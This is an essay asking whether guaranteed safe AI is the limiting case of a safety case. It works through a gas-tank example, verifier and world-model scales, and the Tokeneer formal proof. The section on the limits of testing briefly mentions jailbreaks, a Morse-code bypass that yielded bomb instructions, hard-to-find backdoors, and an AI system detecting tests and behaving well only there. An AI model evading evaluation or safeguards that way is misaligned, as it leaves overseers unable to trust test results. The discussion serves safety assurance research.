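# Whether guaranteed safe AI is the limiting case of a safety case

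## What safety cases and guaranteed safe AI each set out to show

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons, and in the last few years AI developers and governments have begun to consider them for AI. Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a newer, more mathematical family of proposed approaches for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is either a formal proof that the system meets a safety specification or a proven bound on the risk that it does not, and it holds relative to a mathematical model of the world.

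Safety cases and guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) both respond to the demand that whoever releases a potentially dangerous system should be able to show why it is safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that named GS AI, argues that high confidence in a system takes "a positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees". That wording suggests that GS AI is the limiting case of a safety case, one whose evidence is as strong as possible. Alternatively, a proof may be only one part of a safety case, and the developer would still have much else to show. A regulator needs to know which is right to decide whether to ask for anything more once a developer hands over a checked proof.

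Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies safety cases for advanced AI models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, pays for the Safeguarded AI programme, which pursues the guaranteed safe approach. The 2024 paper lists ARIA as Dalrymple's affiliation.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases were introduced as an alternative to rulebooks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assuring safety once meant following set design rules for a product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer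 has to argue that it is safe.

The standard British definition of a safety case is in Defence Standard 00-56, which sets terms for military contractors. Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of the system "for a given application in a given environment". The contractor must supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument, and must work in a way that can uncover counter-evidence (evidence that could refute a safety claim). Under the ministry's guidance to its own project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the evidence may be factual, historical, analytical, test or judgemental information.

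Buhl and colleagues break the definition into four components:

- The *scope* fixes the conditions under which the case holds, such as which version of the system is in use, by whom, and with which safeguards running.
- The *objectives* state what "safe enough" means. They have to concern outcomes, so "we ran the best available tests" will not do. One illustrative objective for an AI system is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths.
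- The *arguments* explain why the evidence is relevant and why it suffices.
- The *evidence* consists of the test results, analyses, expert reports and records themselves.

Critics of safety cases think they create false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

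In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe the reasoning in a safety case as a precise claim, some evidence, and an argument linking the two.

For example, a factory might have a tank of compressed gas whose steel can safely hold 10 bar. A pressure switch shuts the inlet at 9 bar, and if the switch fails, a relief valve opens at 9.5. The owner's top claim is that, in this factory and with yearly maintenance, the chance of the pressure passing 10 bar in any one year is at most one in ten thousand. The owner argues that the pressure can pass 10 bar only if the switch and the relief valve both fail. Each has at most a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, so the chance that both fail in the same year is at most 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten thousand.

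Different evidence supports each premise. Drawings of the pipework support the claim that both devices have to fail, the manufacturers' failure records support the two figures, and an engineer's inspection supports independence. A good reviewer will probably examine independence most closely. If the switch and the valve are on the same narrow pipe, a single blockage can disable both, and the owner cannot justify multiplying the two figures.

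### The parts of a guaranteed safe system

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe (GS) AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier (Definition 3.1). The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, in a form others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

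Suppose the factory replaces the pressure switch with a small neural network that has learned to fill the tank cheaply, and the owner wants a guarantee that does not depend on the relief valve. Once a minute, the network takes in the pressure reading and sets how much gas to let in. It may be that nobody understands why it picks those amounts. GS AI does not require anyone to, because the guarantee is about what the system does, however it was produced.

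The world model for this tank can be one line. Write p(t) for the pressure at minute t, u(t) for the rise in pressure from the gas that the network lets in, and d(t) for the fall in pressure from the gas that workers draw off. Then:

p(t+1) = p(t) + u(t) − d(t)

The owner does not know how much gas the workers will draw in any minute, so the model allows d(t) to be any amount from zero to the entire contents of the tank, without predicting which. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way, by giving the model a set of things that people might do and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each of them.

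The specification is that the tank's pressure, p(t), stays at or below 10 bar at every minute. Without a world model, the owner could state and verify only a rule about the network's inputs and outputs, such as "at a reading of 9 bar, let in no more than 1 bar of gas", and would have no formal way to connect that rule to the pressure an hour later.

The verifier first shows that the network never lets in more gas than there is room for, so that u is at most 10 − p for every reading p between 0 and 10. This is easy for a common type of small network. With a single input, the graph of the network's output against the reading is made of finitely many straight pieces. The limit 10 − p is also a straight line, so if the output exceeds the limit anywhere on a piece, it does so at one of the ends. A program can therefore cover every possible reading by finding all the bends and checking them and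 both ends of the range. The verifier then uses induction over time. If p(t) is at most 10, then p(t+1) is at most p(t) + (10 − p(t)), which is 10. So if the tank starts at or below 10 bar, the pressure never passes 10 bar, whatever the workers do.

The verifier can write this reasoning down as a proof certificate, which a small, trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. Where no full proof is available, they accept some weaker guarantees, such as a sound bound, which is a proven upper limit on the true probability of failure within the model.

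The formal version of the definition expresses this in numbers. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next (a set, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right). A specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI system with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For the tank, the natural value is the lowest probability, across everything the workers might do, that the pressure stays at or below 10 bar, and the proof shows that this probability is exactly 1.

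Definition 3.1 also sets three conditions. First, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Somebody has to set the tank's limit at 10 bar and choose between "never" and "once in ten thousand years" as the standard, and the people who live next to the factory arguably have a claim to be heard. Second, the verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model, which the two-step proof does. Third, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and should overapproximate them conservatively where feasible. A sound overapproximation allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so that what is safe in the model is safe in reality. The tank's model does this for the gas that workers draw off, but the condition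 also applies to anything else that can change the pressure.

### Three senses of "limiting case"

A circle is the limiting case of a regular polygon as the number of sides grows. If GS AI is the limiting case of a safety case, then some feature of safety cases likewise reaches its extreme in GS AI. People can mean at least three different things by this, and the tank example shows how they differ.

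The *limit of evidence* is the strongest kind of evidence that a safety case can contain. An engineer who tested the factory's network on ten thousand pressure readings and found no violation would still not know what it does at the readings in between, whereas the check at the bends covers every reading. If no kind of evidence is stronger than a checked proof, as advocates of GS AI hold, then the factory has reached the limit of evidence for one claim, that the network keeps the pressure at or below 10 bar in the model.

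The *limit of inference* is an argument whose conclusion follows logically from its premises. It concerns only how the parts of a case fit together, not the quality of the evidence. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, John Rushby (2013), a computer scientist at SRI International, writes that a safety case has to settle both how complete and accurate our knowledge of the system is and how accurate our reasoning is given that knowledge. Only the reasoning, he says, can in principle be reduced to logic and checked by machine. In later slides, Rushby (2017) applies the distinction to each step of an argument. People have to weigh evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim about the world, while logic can govern reasoning steps, which go from some claims to a further claim.

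The owner can base the new case for the tank on two premises. The first is that the network keeps the pressure at or below 10 bar in the model, and the evidence for this is the proof. The second is that the model allows for everything the real tank can do. Together they entail that the real pressure stays at or below 10 bar, so the case reaches the limit of inference. The old case for the switch and the relief valve also reaches that limit, because the figure of one in ten thousand follows from its premises by arithmetic, even though those premises rest only on drawings, failure records and an inspection. A deductive argument can rest on modest evidence, and Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, asks for this combination of reasoning that approaches the standard of mathematical proof and premises that may be equivocal.

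The *limit of doubt* is a far more demanding standard, a case that leaves no doubt about the real system. Rushby (2016) lists reasons why an assurance case (the same form of argument as a safety case, but applied to any property) cannot be expected to prove its claim, including random faults, incomplete knowledge of the world and of the system itself, and tools that may be flawed or rest on unexamined assumptions.

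The tank falls short of this limit because the model has no term for temperature. Suppose the network fills the tank to 9.8 bar at 20 degrees Celsius and then correctly shuts the inlet. The afternoon sun warms the gas to 40 degrees. Pressure in a closed tank rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so it increases by about 7 percent, to nearly 10.5 bar. The network has done what the verifier proved it would do, and no step of the proof is wrong, but the proof rests on a false premise about the model. Definition 3.1 requires the model to cover all relevant effects, and the tank never met that condition. The verifier could not detect this because it works on the model and has no access to the tank.

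An engineer who spots the problem can add temperature to the model, lower the filling limit to 9.3 bar and prove the result again for gas that stays between 20 and 40 degrees. Someone then has to justify that temperature range, most likely with weather records.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and show, in a simple case, how to account for this in the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved a system safe in the model over n steps, the probability that the system is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)^n. The tank's model uses one-minute steps, so a year has 525,600 steps. If ε is one in a billion, the lower bound for the year is about 99.95 percent. If ε is one in a million, it is about 59 percent. The proof is the same in both cases, and the owner has to estimate ε from other sources, such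 as gauge calibrations and the record of similar tanks.

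## The view that proof is the strongest grade of safety evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a positive safety case, which may use "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments", so it can include proofs. They place methods for assessing safety on a single spectrum. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) are easier than GS AI methods but give weaker assurance. If they are right, a regulator who receives a checked proof instead of test results has stronger evidence of the same kind.

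Proponents cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers later gained a deeper theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from theory rather than from better materials and inspection, but they are consistent with the claim that theory can improve safety well beyond what trial and error achieves.

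Nobody knows when the most dangerous AI systems will arrive, so Dalrymple and colleagues want researchers to work along the whole spectrum at once and have the best feasible method ready at each stage. They expect evaluations to remain useful but claim that evaluations alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical systems.

### Why testing stops short of a guarantee

Tests can support a numerical bound on a system's failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. Engineers can strengthen such a bound by testing with hostile inputs, by varying conditions at random in simulation, or by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, as the factory owner did with the switch and the relief valve. All of these methods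 assume that the tested inputs resemble the ones the system will meet in use. The paper gives four reasons to doubt that assumption.

Testing can miss inputs that make a system behave harmfully. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, describes a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In the extreme case, someone plants a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger.

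Attackers also search for dangerous inputs, and they may be better at it than the testers. A system might even detect that it is being tested, from features found only in the test environment, and behave well there. More tests of the same kind would then only produce more good behaviour. Conditions also change after the tests end. People may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the million safe miles would then no longer be a good guide. Powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself, so Dalrymple and colleagues tell developers to assume that conditions will shift.

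A proof that covers every possible input addresses the first three problems, because it leaves no input for testers to miss, for attackers to find or for the system to recognise as a test. It helps less when conditions change, as when the proof for the factory's tank gave no protection on a hot afternoon. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

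The best-known failures of testing come from chatbots, for which proof is not yet an alternative, so these examples support proof less than they first appear to. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that she does not think the approach is promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety.

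Testing is good enough for some purposes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, accepts that it is often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences, such as demographic bias. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect to need world models mainly for more dangerous systems, beginning with those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### The verifier scale

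Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee each would give if it worked as intended. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the network that fills the tank.

| Level | What the verifier provides | What this could mean for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The owner installs the network on trust |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | An engineer tries a few readings that seem risky |
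| 2 | Standardised tests, which outsiders can audit and compare across systems | Every factory tries the same hundred readings |
| 3 | Tests built from a template with random details | A program picks random starting pressures and withdrawals |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, in which a tool chooses new tests in light of earlier responses | The tool finds a reading where the network nearly lets in too much gas, and tries the readings around it |
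| 5 | White-box fuzzing, in which the tool also uses the system's internal states | The tool looks for readings that activate untested parts of the network |
| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | The tool samples readings without end |
| 7 | The same eventual coverage, with the likeliest trouble spots first | The tool starts with readings near 10 bar |
| 8 | Eventual coverage, plus a formula for how much remains after a finite time | The engineer can stop and state what share of the range is still unchecked |
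| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero in the model | A program checks the network at every bend and completes the proof over time |
| 10 | A sound bound whose proof people can read and check themselves | An engineer follows the whole proof on one page |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees. They do not argue separately for drawing the line there, but the definitions suggest that it depends on what the developer knows when the search stops. Suppose the network fails on one millionth of its possible readings. A random search will almost certainly find a failure if it runs long enough, yet after 100,000 readings it still has about a 90 percent chance of having found none. An engineer at level 6 or 7 cannot then tell this network from a safe one. At level 8, an engineer who has covered nine tenths of the range knows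 that one tenth remains unchecked. At level 9, the true probability of failure in the model cannot exceed the stated bound.

Ammann uses the same distinction against critics who think GS AI promises certainty. She separates proofs that a statement is true, proofs of a sound bound, and proofs that an estimate will converge on the right answer given enough computation. The estimate becomes more trustworthy as the computation continues, but its value at any given moment is not fully reliable, because the search may have missed an entire region of failures.

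The label "guaranteed safe" also covers weaker guarantees. Definition 3.1 includes asymptotic guarantees (those that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation), so a system with a level 6 or 7 verifier might qualify. A regulator would have to ask the developer which kind of guarantee the system has.

The difference between levels 9 and 10 matters less. Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since a program can check it. Level 10 adds the convenience of a readable proof.

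A high level also does not mean a low risk. A proof that the tank has at most a 30 percent chance of bursting this year is a sound bound, so it belongs at level 9. The level indicates how far a regulator can trust the 30 percent figure, not whether that risk is acceptable.

### The scales for world models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues give world models and safety specifications their own scales.

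The scale for world models has six levels:

- At level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- At level 1 the developer uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- At level 2 a machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
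- At level 3 human experts fully audit the causal models, which a machine may have helped to write.
- At level 4 someone has formally verified that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- At level 5 there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

The scale for specifications has eight levels:

- At level 0 there is no specification.
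- At level 1 a group of people judge safety by their intuitions and preferences.
- At level 2 the specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- At level 3 people write formal specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
- At level 4 the specification is in formal logic, but neural networks connect some of its terms to the world.
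- At level 5 an AI system assembles the specification from parts that humans have audited.
- At level 6 people write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive properties, which takes substantial effort.
- At level 7 the specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context.

The tank's specification, that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar, is at level 3. Its one-line world model would also be at level 3 if experts had fully audited it, and its short proof would be at level 10.

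The scales constrain one another. A level 5 guarantee uses no world model, so errors in a world model can't invalidate it. But the guarantee must then hold in every possible world. A verifier can prove this for a rule about the network's inputs and outputs, but not for any specification about the pressure in the tank. More comprehensive specifications usually require more of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice.

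### Whether the three scales form one spectrum

A level 9 verifier can work with a level 1 world model. Suppose the factory trains a black-box simulator on one winter's records, and a verifier proves that in this simulator the yearly chance of the pressure exceeding 10 bar is at most one in ten million. The records include no hot days, so the simulator may not model the gas warming in the sun. The bound is therefore poor evidence about the tank in July, even though it is correct for the simulator.

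Dalrymple and colleagues rank the methods within each scale but give no rule for combining the three scales into a grade for the whole argument. An average would be meaningless because the levels put methods in order without measuring the distance between them. Grading the argument by its weakest component is more sensible, since a good proof cannot make up for a bad model. But levels on different scales are not comparable, so there is no way to tell whether a level 3 specification is weaker than a level 4 world model. The scales can be used to compare two systems only when one is at least as high as the other on all three.

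They do not settle the most important comparison here, between proofs and tests. Suppose a second factory has no proof, only pressure records from an identical tank over two summers. Its verifier is near the bottom of the scale, yet a sensible reviewer would probably trust those records more than the winter simulator about what happens in July. Tests on the real tank do not need a model of it. An owner who replaces the tests with a proof covers far more inputs but loses direct observation of the tank.

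The claim of a single spectrum is therefore most convincing when the world model and specification stay the same and only the verifier improves. If two engineers use the same model of the tank, the one who proves a sound bound on its behaviour has stronger evidence than the one who samples it. A developer who replaces field tests with a proof changes both the verifier and the world model, so we cannot tell from the verifier scale alone whether the evidence has improved.

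Other classifications avoid a single ranking. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification and expert judgement as different types of evidence, each with its own standards of quality. Good expert evidence draws on diverse expertise and includes the reasoning behind it. Good formal verification needs sound proofs, properly qualified tools, and a verified model that corresponds to the system the developer built. On that approach, the proof in the winter simulator is a poor example of formal verification.

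Advocates of GS AI could reply that they would also reject the winter simulator, because it leaves out effects that Definition 3.1 requires a world model to cover. That is fair, but it implies that a level 9 verifier does not by itself make the evidence strong. The levels also describe what a method would provide "if successfully implemented", so someone still has to show that the implementation succeeded.

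### Whether every method has the same problem

Critics of GS AI focus on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince others that the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

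The tank example shows why it helps to state assumptions explicitly. A reviewer who reads the pressure equation can see that it has no term for temperature. Relying on ten thousand successful tests in a cool building also assumes that heat does not matter, but that assumption may not appear anywhere in the test results. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state the premises behind a risk estimate so that regulators and the public can challenge them. The advantage depends on the kind of world model, however, because a reviewer cannot read the assumptions about heat built into a level 1 simulator.

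The reply is less convincing as a defence of how much a proof assumes. The tank's proof failed because nobody had listed sunlight as a cause of rising pressure. A working relief valve that opens at 9.5 bar would have protected the tank, because it responds to pressure whatever the cause. Relying on the valve also requires assumptions, such as that it is not stuck and can release gas fast enough, but it does not require a complete list of causes. Methods can differ greatly in how much they assume, even if none is free of assumptions. Ammann says, more carefully, that it is not clear that GS AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

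Dalrymple and colleagues go further, writing that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. The relief valve is a reason for some caution about this claim, because engineers can guard against a hazard without being able to predict it. An advocate could answer that the valve belongs in the world model, and that a very rough model is accurate enough once it includes the valve. This is a good answer for the tank, but it is harder to apply to an AI system whose possible harms are varied and have no single measurable sign like pressure.

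Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that dangerous AI would itself show that good world models are possible. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could hardly do if the world were too chaotic to predict. But GS AI needs a model that people can audit, and a system might predict the world in ways that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour. They respond by allowing for a set of possible behaviours, as the tank's model does with the workers. This keeps the model readable, but the larger the set, the harder it is to prove anything useful.

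### Later statements by the same researchers

Dalrymple contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, and Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, were on its planning committee. The *Singapore Consensus* places proof within a larger group of methods that give quantitative, high-confidence assurance that a system meets its specification. It describes formal verification as "the special case" that provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". This is close to the idea of a limiting case, since a proven bound on the probability of failure becomes an ordinary proof of safety when the bound reaches zero.

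In the same document, published in 2025, Tegmark and colleagues present proof as the extreme case of one kind of evidence, and do not suggest that it could replace the rest of the safety case. They list quantitative and formal verification beside robustness testing and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) as techniques that can supply evidence for a safety case. They define verification as checking whether the developer built the system right, and validation as checking whether the developer built the right system. They say that assurance requires both, along with sound specification, design and implementation. They also state that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems (the most capable AI models).

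In a July 2026 interview for *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described a narrower aim and said that Safeguarded AI was never meant to prove an AI system safe. Developers would keep an unsafe system in a secure container, have it produce something useful, such as a piece of software, and release the product only with a proof that it meets set criteria. The 2024 paper had already allowed the verifier to check an AI system's output instead of the system itself. The change of target matters for the grade of the evidence because a single product is far easier to specify and model than a general-purpose AI system.

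His account to The Cognitive Revolution also rules out combinations like a sound proof in an unreadable simulator. The assumptions behind each proof would be explicit scientific models, which he imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists might audit with help from AI. Neural networks could still do some of the calculations, provided the proof bounds their errors. The proofs might be too complex for anyone to understand, which would put them at level 9. He says such a proof would establish that, "if science is true", the probability of the bad outcome is small.

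Dalrymple thinks that developers could build safety cases on this basis for narrow uses where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. The AI system would work only on problems with a single correct answer, so it could not hide anything harmful in its choice of answer. He estimates that such tasks generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP. He no longer expects governments and companies to coordinate to confine powerful AI to these uses, though he still thinks the approach is technically feasible.

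## The view that a proof is one item of evidence inside a safety case

Some engineers already put formal proofs into assurance cases, such as those for aircraft software and secure buildings. They use a proof to support one particular claim and support the other claims by other means. Rushby (2016) says in his lecture slides that formal verification is evidence, not part of the argument. If he is right, a regulator who receives a checked proof should ask which claim it supports and what supports the other claims.

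### The formalisation pattern

Assurance cases often reuse argument patterns, templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describe software for writing assurance cases that they and their colleagues have used on unmanned aircraft projects. Later researchers credit them with the formalisation pattern, a template for using a proof to support a claim of the form "system S meets requirement R". Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* that the pattern derives this claim from three others: the formal model of S is valid, the formal requirement correctly captures R, and the formal model satisfies the formal requirement.

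These claims correspond closely to the three components of guaranteed safe AI. The table applies them to the factory's tank.

| Claim in the pattern | GS AI component | What it means for the tank | Usual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formal model is valid | World model | The pressure equation allows for everything that can change the pressure | Review, records and tests |
| The formal requirement captures the informal one | Safety specification | "p(t) is at most 10 at every minute" is what the owner means by never overfilling the tank | Review |
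| The model satisfies the formal requirement | Verifier | The check at the bends and the induction over time are both correct | Proof |

Only the last claim can be proved, because a proof has to start from formal premises. The other two compare something formal with something that is not, such as a steel tank or the owner's intentions. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, say that engineers usually support these two claims by manual review.

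The pattern differs slightly from GS AI in that its "formal model" describes the system that the engineers are building, whereas a world model describes what that system affects. The tank's proof needs both, because it combines a description of the network with the pressure equation. Someone therefore also has to confirm that the network described in the proof is the one running at the factory.

Advocates of GS AI can accept all of this. Definition 3.1 already sets conditions for the world model and the specification as well as for the verifier, so a system that meets the definition satisfies all three claims in the pattern. But a developer who says that a system meets the definition needs evidence for each claim, and the verifier provides it for only one. The proof is therefore one item of evidence, although GS AI as a whole is more than that.

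The pattern also covers only one requirement at a time. If the steel has rusted, the tank could burst at 8 bar, and the claim that the pressure never passes 10 bar would still be true. The owner's safety case also needs the claim that the tank will not burst if kept below 10 bar, which an inspector with an ultrasonic gauge can support better than a verifier can.

Engineers can sometimes make the claim about the model easier to support. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, use proofs to show that a vehicle's safety requirements have been divided correctly among its components. They then turn the formal models into requirements on the components. They expect this to reduce the reviews and tests needed to check the division of requirements. At the factory, an engineer might prove that the tank is safe if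 the gauge is accurate to 0.1 bar and the inlet shuts within a second. The engineer can then write those two assumptions into the suppliers' contracts, and each supplier can test its own part against them. The method works for parts built to order, but not for assumptions about conditions no supplier controls, such as the afternoon's temperature.

### A worked example: the Tokeneer door

Tokeneer is a system that controls the door to a secure area. The software company Praxis High Integrity Systems developed it with formal methods in the 2000s. It passed an independent assessment at level 5 of 7 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. Researchers have used it as a test case for formal methods ever since.

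A visitor puts a card, or token, into a reader. Three certificates on the card record the visitor's identity, clearance level and fingerprint. The station checks the certificates against each other and compares the visitor's finger with the stored print. If everything matches, it writes a short-term authorisation certificate to the card, which lets the visitor skip the fingerprint check next time. The door unlocks once the visitor removes the card. A guard can also unlock it with an administrator's card.

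Tokeneer has six security requirements. The one that Foster and colleagues call the most challenging, SFR1, says roughly that if the latch is unlocked, the station must possess one of the following:

- a user's card with a valid authorisation certificate
- a user's card with the three valid certificates, together with a successful fingerprint check
- an administrator's card with a valid authorisation certificate and the role of guard.

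Nemouchi and colleagues modelled the station in Isabelle, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and the computer checks every step. The model has one part for the station's internal state and another for the world around it, such as the clock, the fingerprint reader and the physical latch. The station acts through operations of the form "if these conditions hold, make these changes". One operation unlocks the door if the station has approved the visitor and the card is no longer in the reader. Between operations, most of what the station monitors can change in any way, although time can never run backwards. The tank's model treats the workers' withdrawals in the same way.

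The proof has two parts. The first is an induction like the one for the tank. The researchers wrote down conditions, called invariants, that should hold in every state, and Isabelle checked that no operation breaks them. One invariant is that whenever the station is ready to let someone in, it has either a valid authorisation certificate or a matching fingerprint.

The second part works backwards from an unlocked door. For any operation and any desired result, there is a broadest condition on the starting state that guarantees the result, called the weakest precondition. The researchers calculated this condition for the result "the latch is unlocked" and combined it with the invariants. For visitors, the theorem they proved is:

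(the invariants hold) and (the latch is locked) and (the next step will unlock it) ⇒ (the card is valid and the fingerprint matched) or (the authorisation certificate is valid)

A year later, Foster and colleagues extended the result to administrators. They calculated that an administrator can open the door only by choosing the command that overrides the lock. The invariants then imply that the administrator has the role of guard, because no other role includes that command.

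### What the Tokeneer proof does not cover

The 2019 assurance case for SFR1 contains five claims. The top claim, that the station meets SFR1, rests on the three claims of the formalisation pattern. The fifth claim, that the theorem has a proof, supports the third of these. Nemouchi and colleagues supply the proof but do not elaborate on the two claims about validity. In the 2020 version, Foster and colleagues label the claim that the formal requirement captures SFR1 as "assumed", which means reviewers must support it elsewhere.

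The formal version of SFR1 differs from the original in two ways. SFR1 says that the station must possess a card when the latch is unlocked, but the visitor has to take the card out before the door will open. Read literally, the requirement fails every time someone gets in. The formal version avoids this by referring to the station's record of the last card it read. It also concerns the moment at which the latch changes from locked to unlocked, whereas SFR1 concerns the whole time that the latch is unlocked. Both choices are sensible, but Isabelle cannot confirm that they match what the people who wrote SFR1 intended.

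The alarm requirement, SFR3, involves a similar choice. The English version requires an alarm to sound whenever the door or latch is insecure. In the formal version, the alarm sounds if the latch is locked, the door is open and a set time has passed, so a door held open for a few seconds doesn't count as insecure. A security officer might reasonably want a shorter grace period, and could object to the formal requirement without finding any mistake in the proof.

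The claim that the model is valid caused more trouble. SFR2 requires that when the station unlocks the door automatically, the time is close to the visitor's permitted hours. Foster and colleagues found that they could not prove this while staying faithful to the formal version in the original Tokeneer documents. The operation in that version never advances the station's internal clock, so the model can trivially satisfy a requirement that some condition on the time keeps holding. Such a proof would be correct but would provide almost no evidence about when a real door unlocks. The researchers left SFR2 unproved because a repair would have meant modelling how the station reads the clock.

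This episode also counts in favour of formal proof, since the researchers found the problem, along with other gaps, by trying to write one. The original developers had argued for the security requirements only semi-formally. They knew that their specification lacked some of the invariants needed for full proofs, but thought that adding them would take a lot of time and contribute little to assurance. Foster and colleagues added the missing invariants and proved three of the six requirements, largely with automated tools, so a reviewer has to take less on trust than with the older argument.

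The proofs concern Tokeneer's functional specification, which describes what the station should do. A complete case would also have to connect the specification to the detailed design, and the design to the program running on the station. None of the six requirements prevents a visitor from holding the door open for a stranger.

### Formal evidence and formal arguments

A safety case can use formal logic in its evidence and in its argument. The Tokeneer theorem is formal evidence, because the proof supports one claim. An author can also make the argument formal by writing the claims in logic and having a computer check that each one follows from those below it. Either can be formal without the other. For example, the factory's old case for the switch and the relief valve has no formal evidence, but an author could still write its argument in logic.

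The Tokeneer researchers chose formal evidence and a mostly informal argument. They could have expressed the assurance case in the same logic as the theorem, but that would have ruled out informal reasoning and explanation. Their claims are in English, with links to the theorems they rely on. Isabelle checks that every link points to an existing item of the right type. If someone changes the model and a proof fails, the claims that depend on that proof also show errors. But Isabelle does not check that the English claims imply the conclusion, so it would accept an argument with valid links and faulty reasoning.

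*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for stricter reasoning without requiring formal logic. Assurance cases often use inductive steps, in which the lower claims strongly suggest the higher one but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

They give the example of a claim that a testing process is sound. An engineer might support it with three lower claims: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software in use. Those claims do not entail the conclusion, because something else could be wrong with the process. To close the gap, the engineer adds a side claim that these are the only threats to soundness, and has to find evidence for it. If the evidence is not available yet, the engineer can add a side claim that amounts to "something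 is missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported.

For the tank, the side claim is that the model accounts for everything that can change the pressure. The argument is deductive only if someone writes that claim down, and an engineer who has to support it will probably list the causes of rising pressure and eventually think of the sun. The proof does not require such a list. Stating and supporting the side claim would have caught the factory's mistake. The argument requires this step, and the factory could have taken it with or without a proof.

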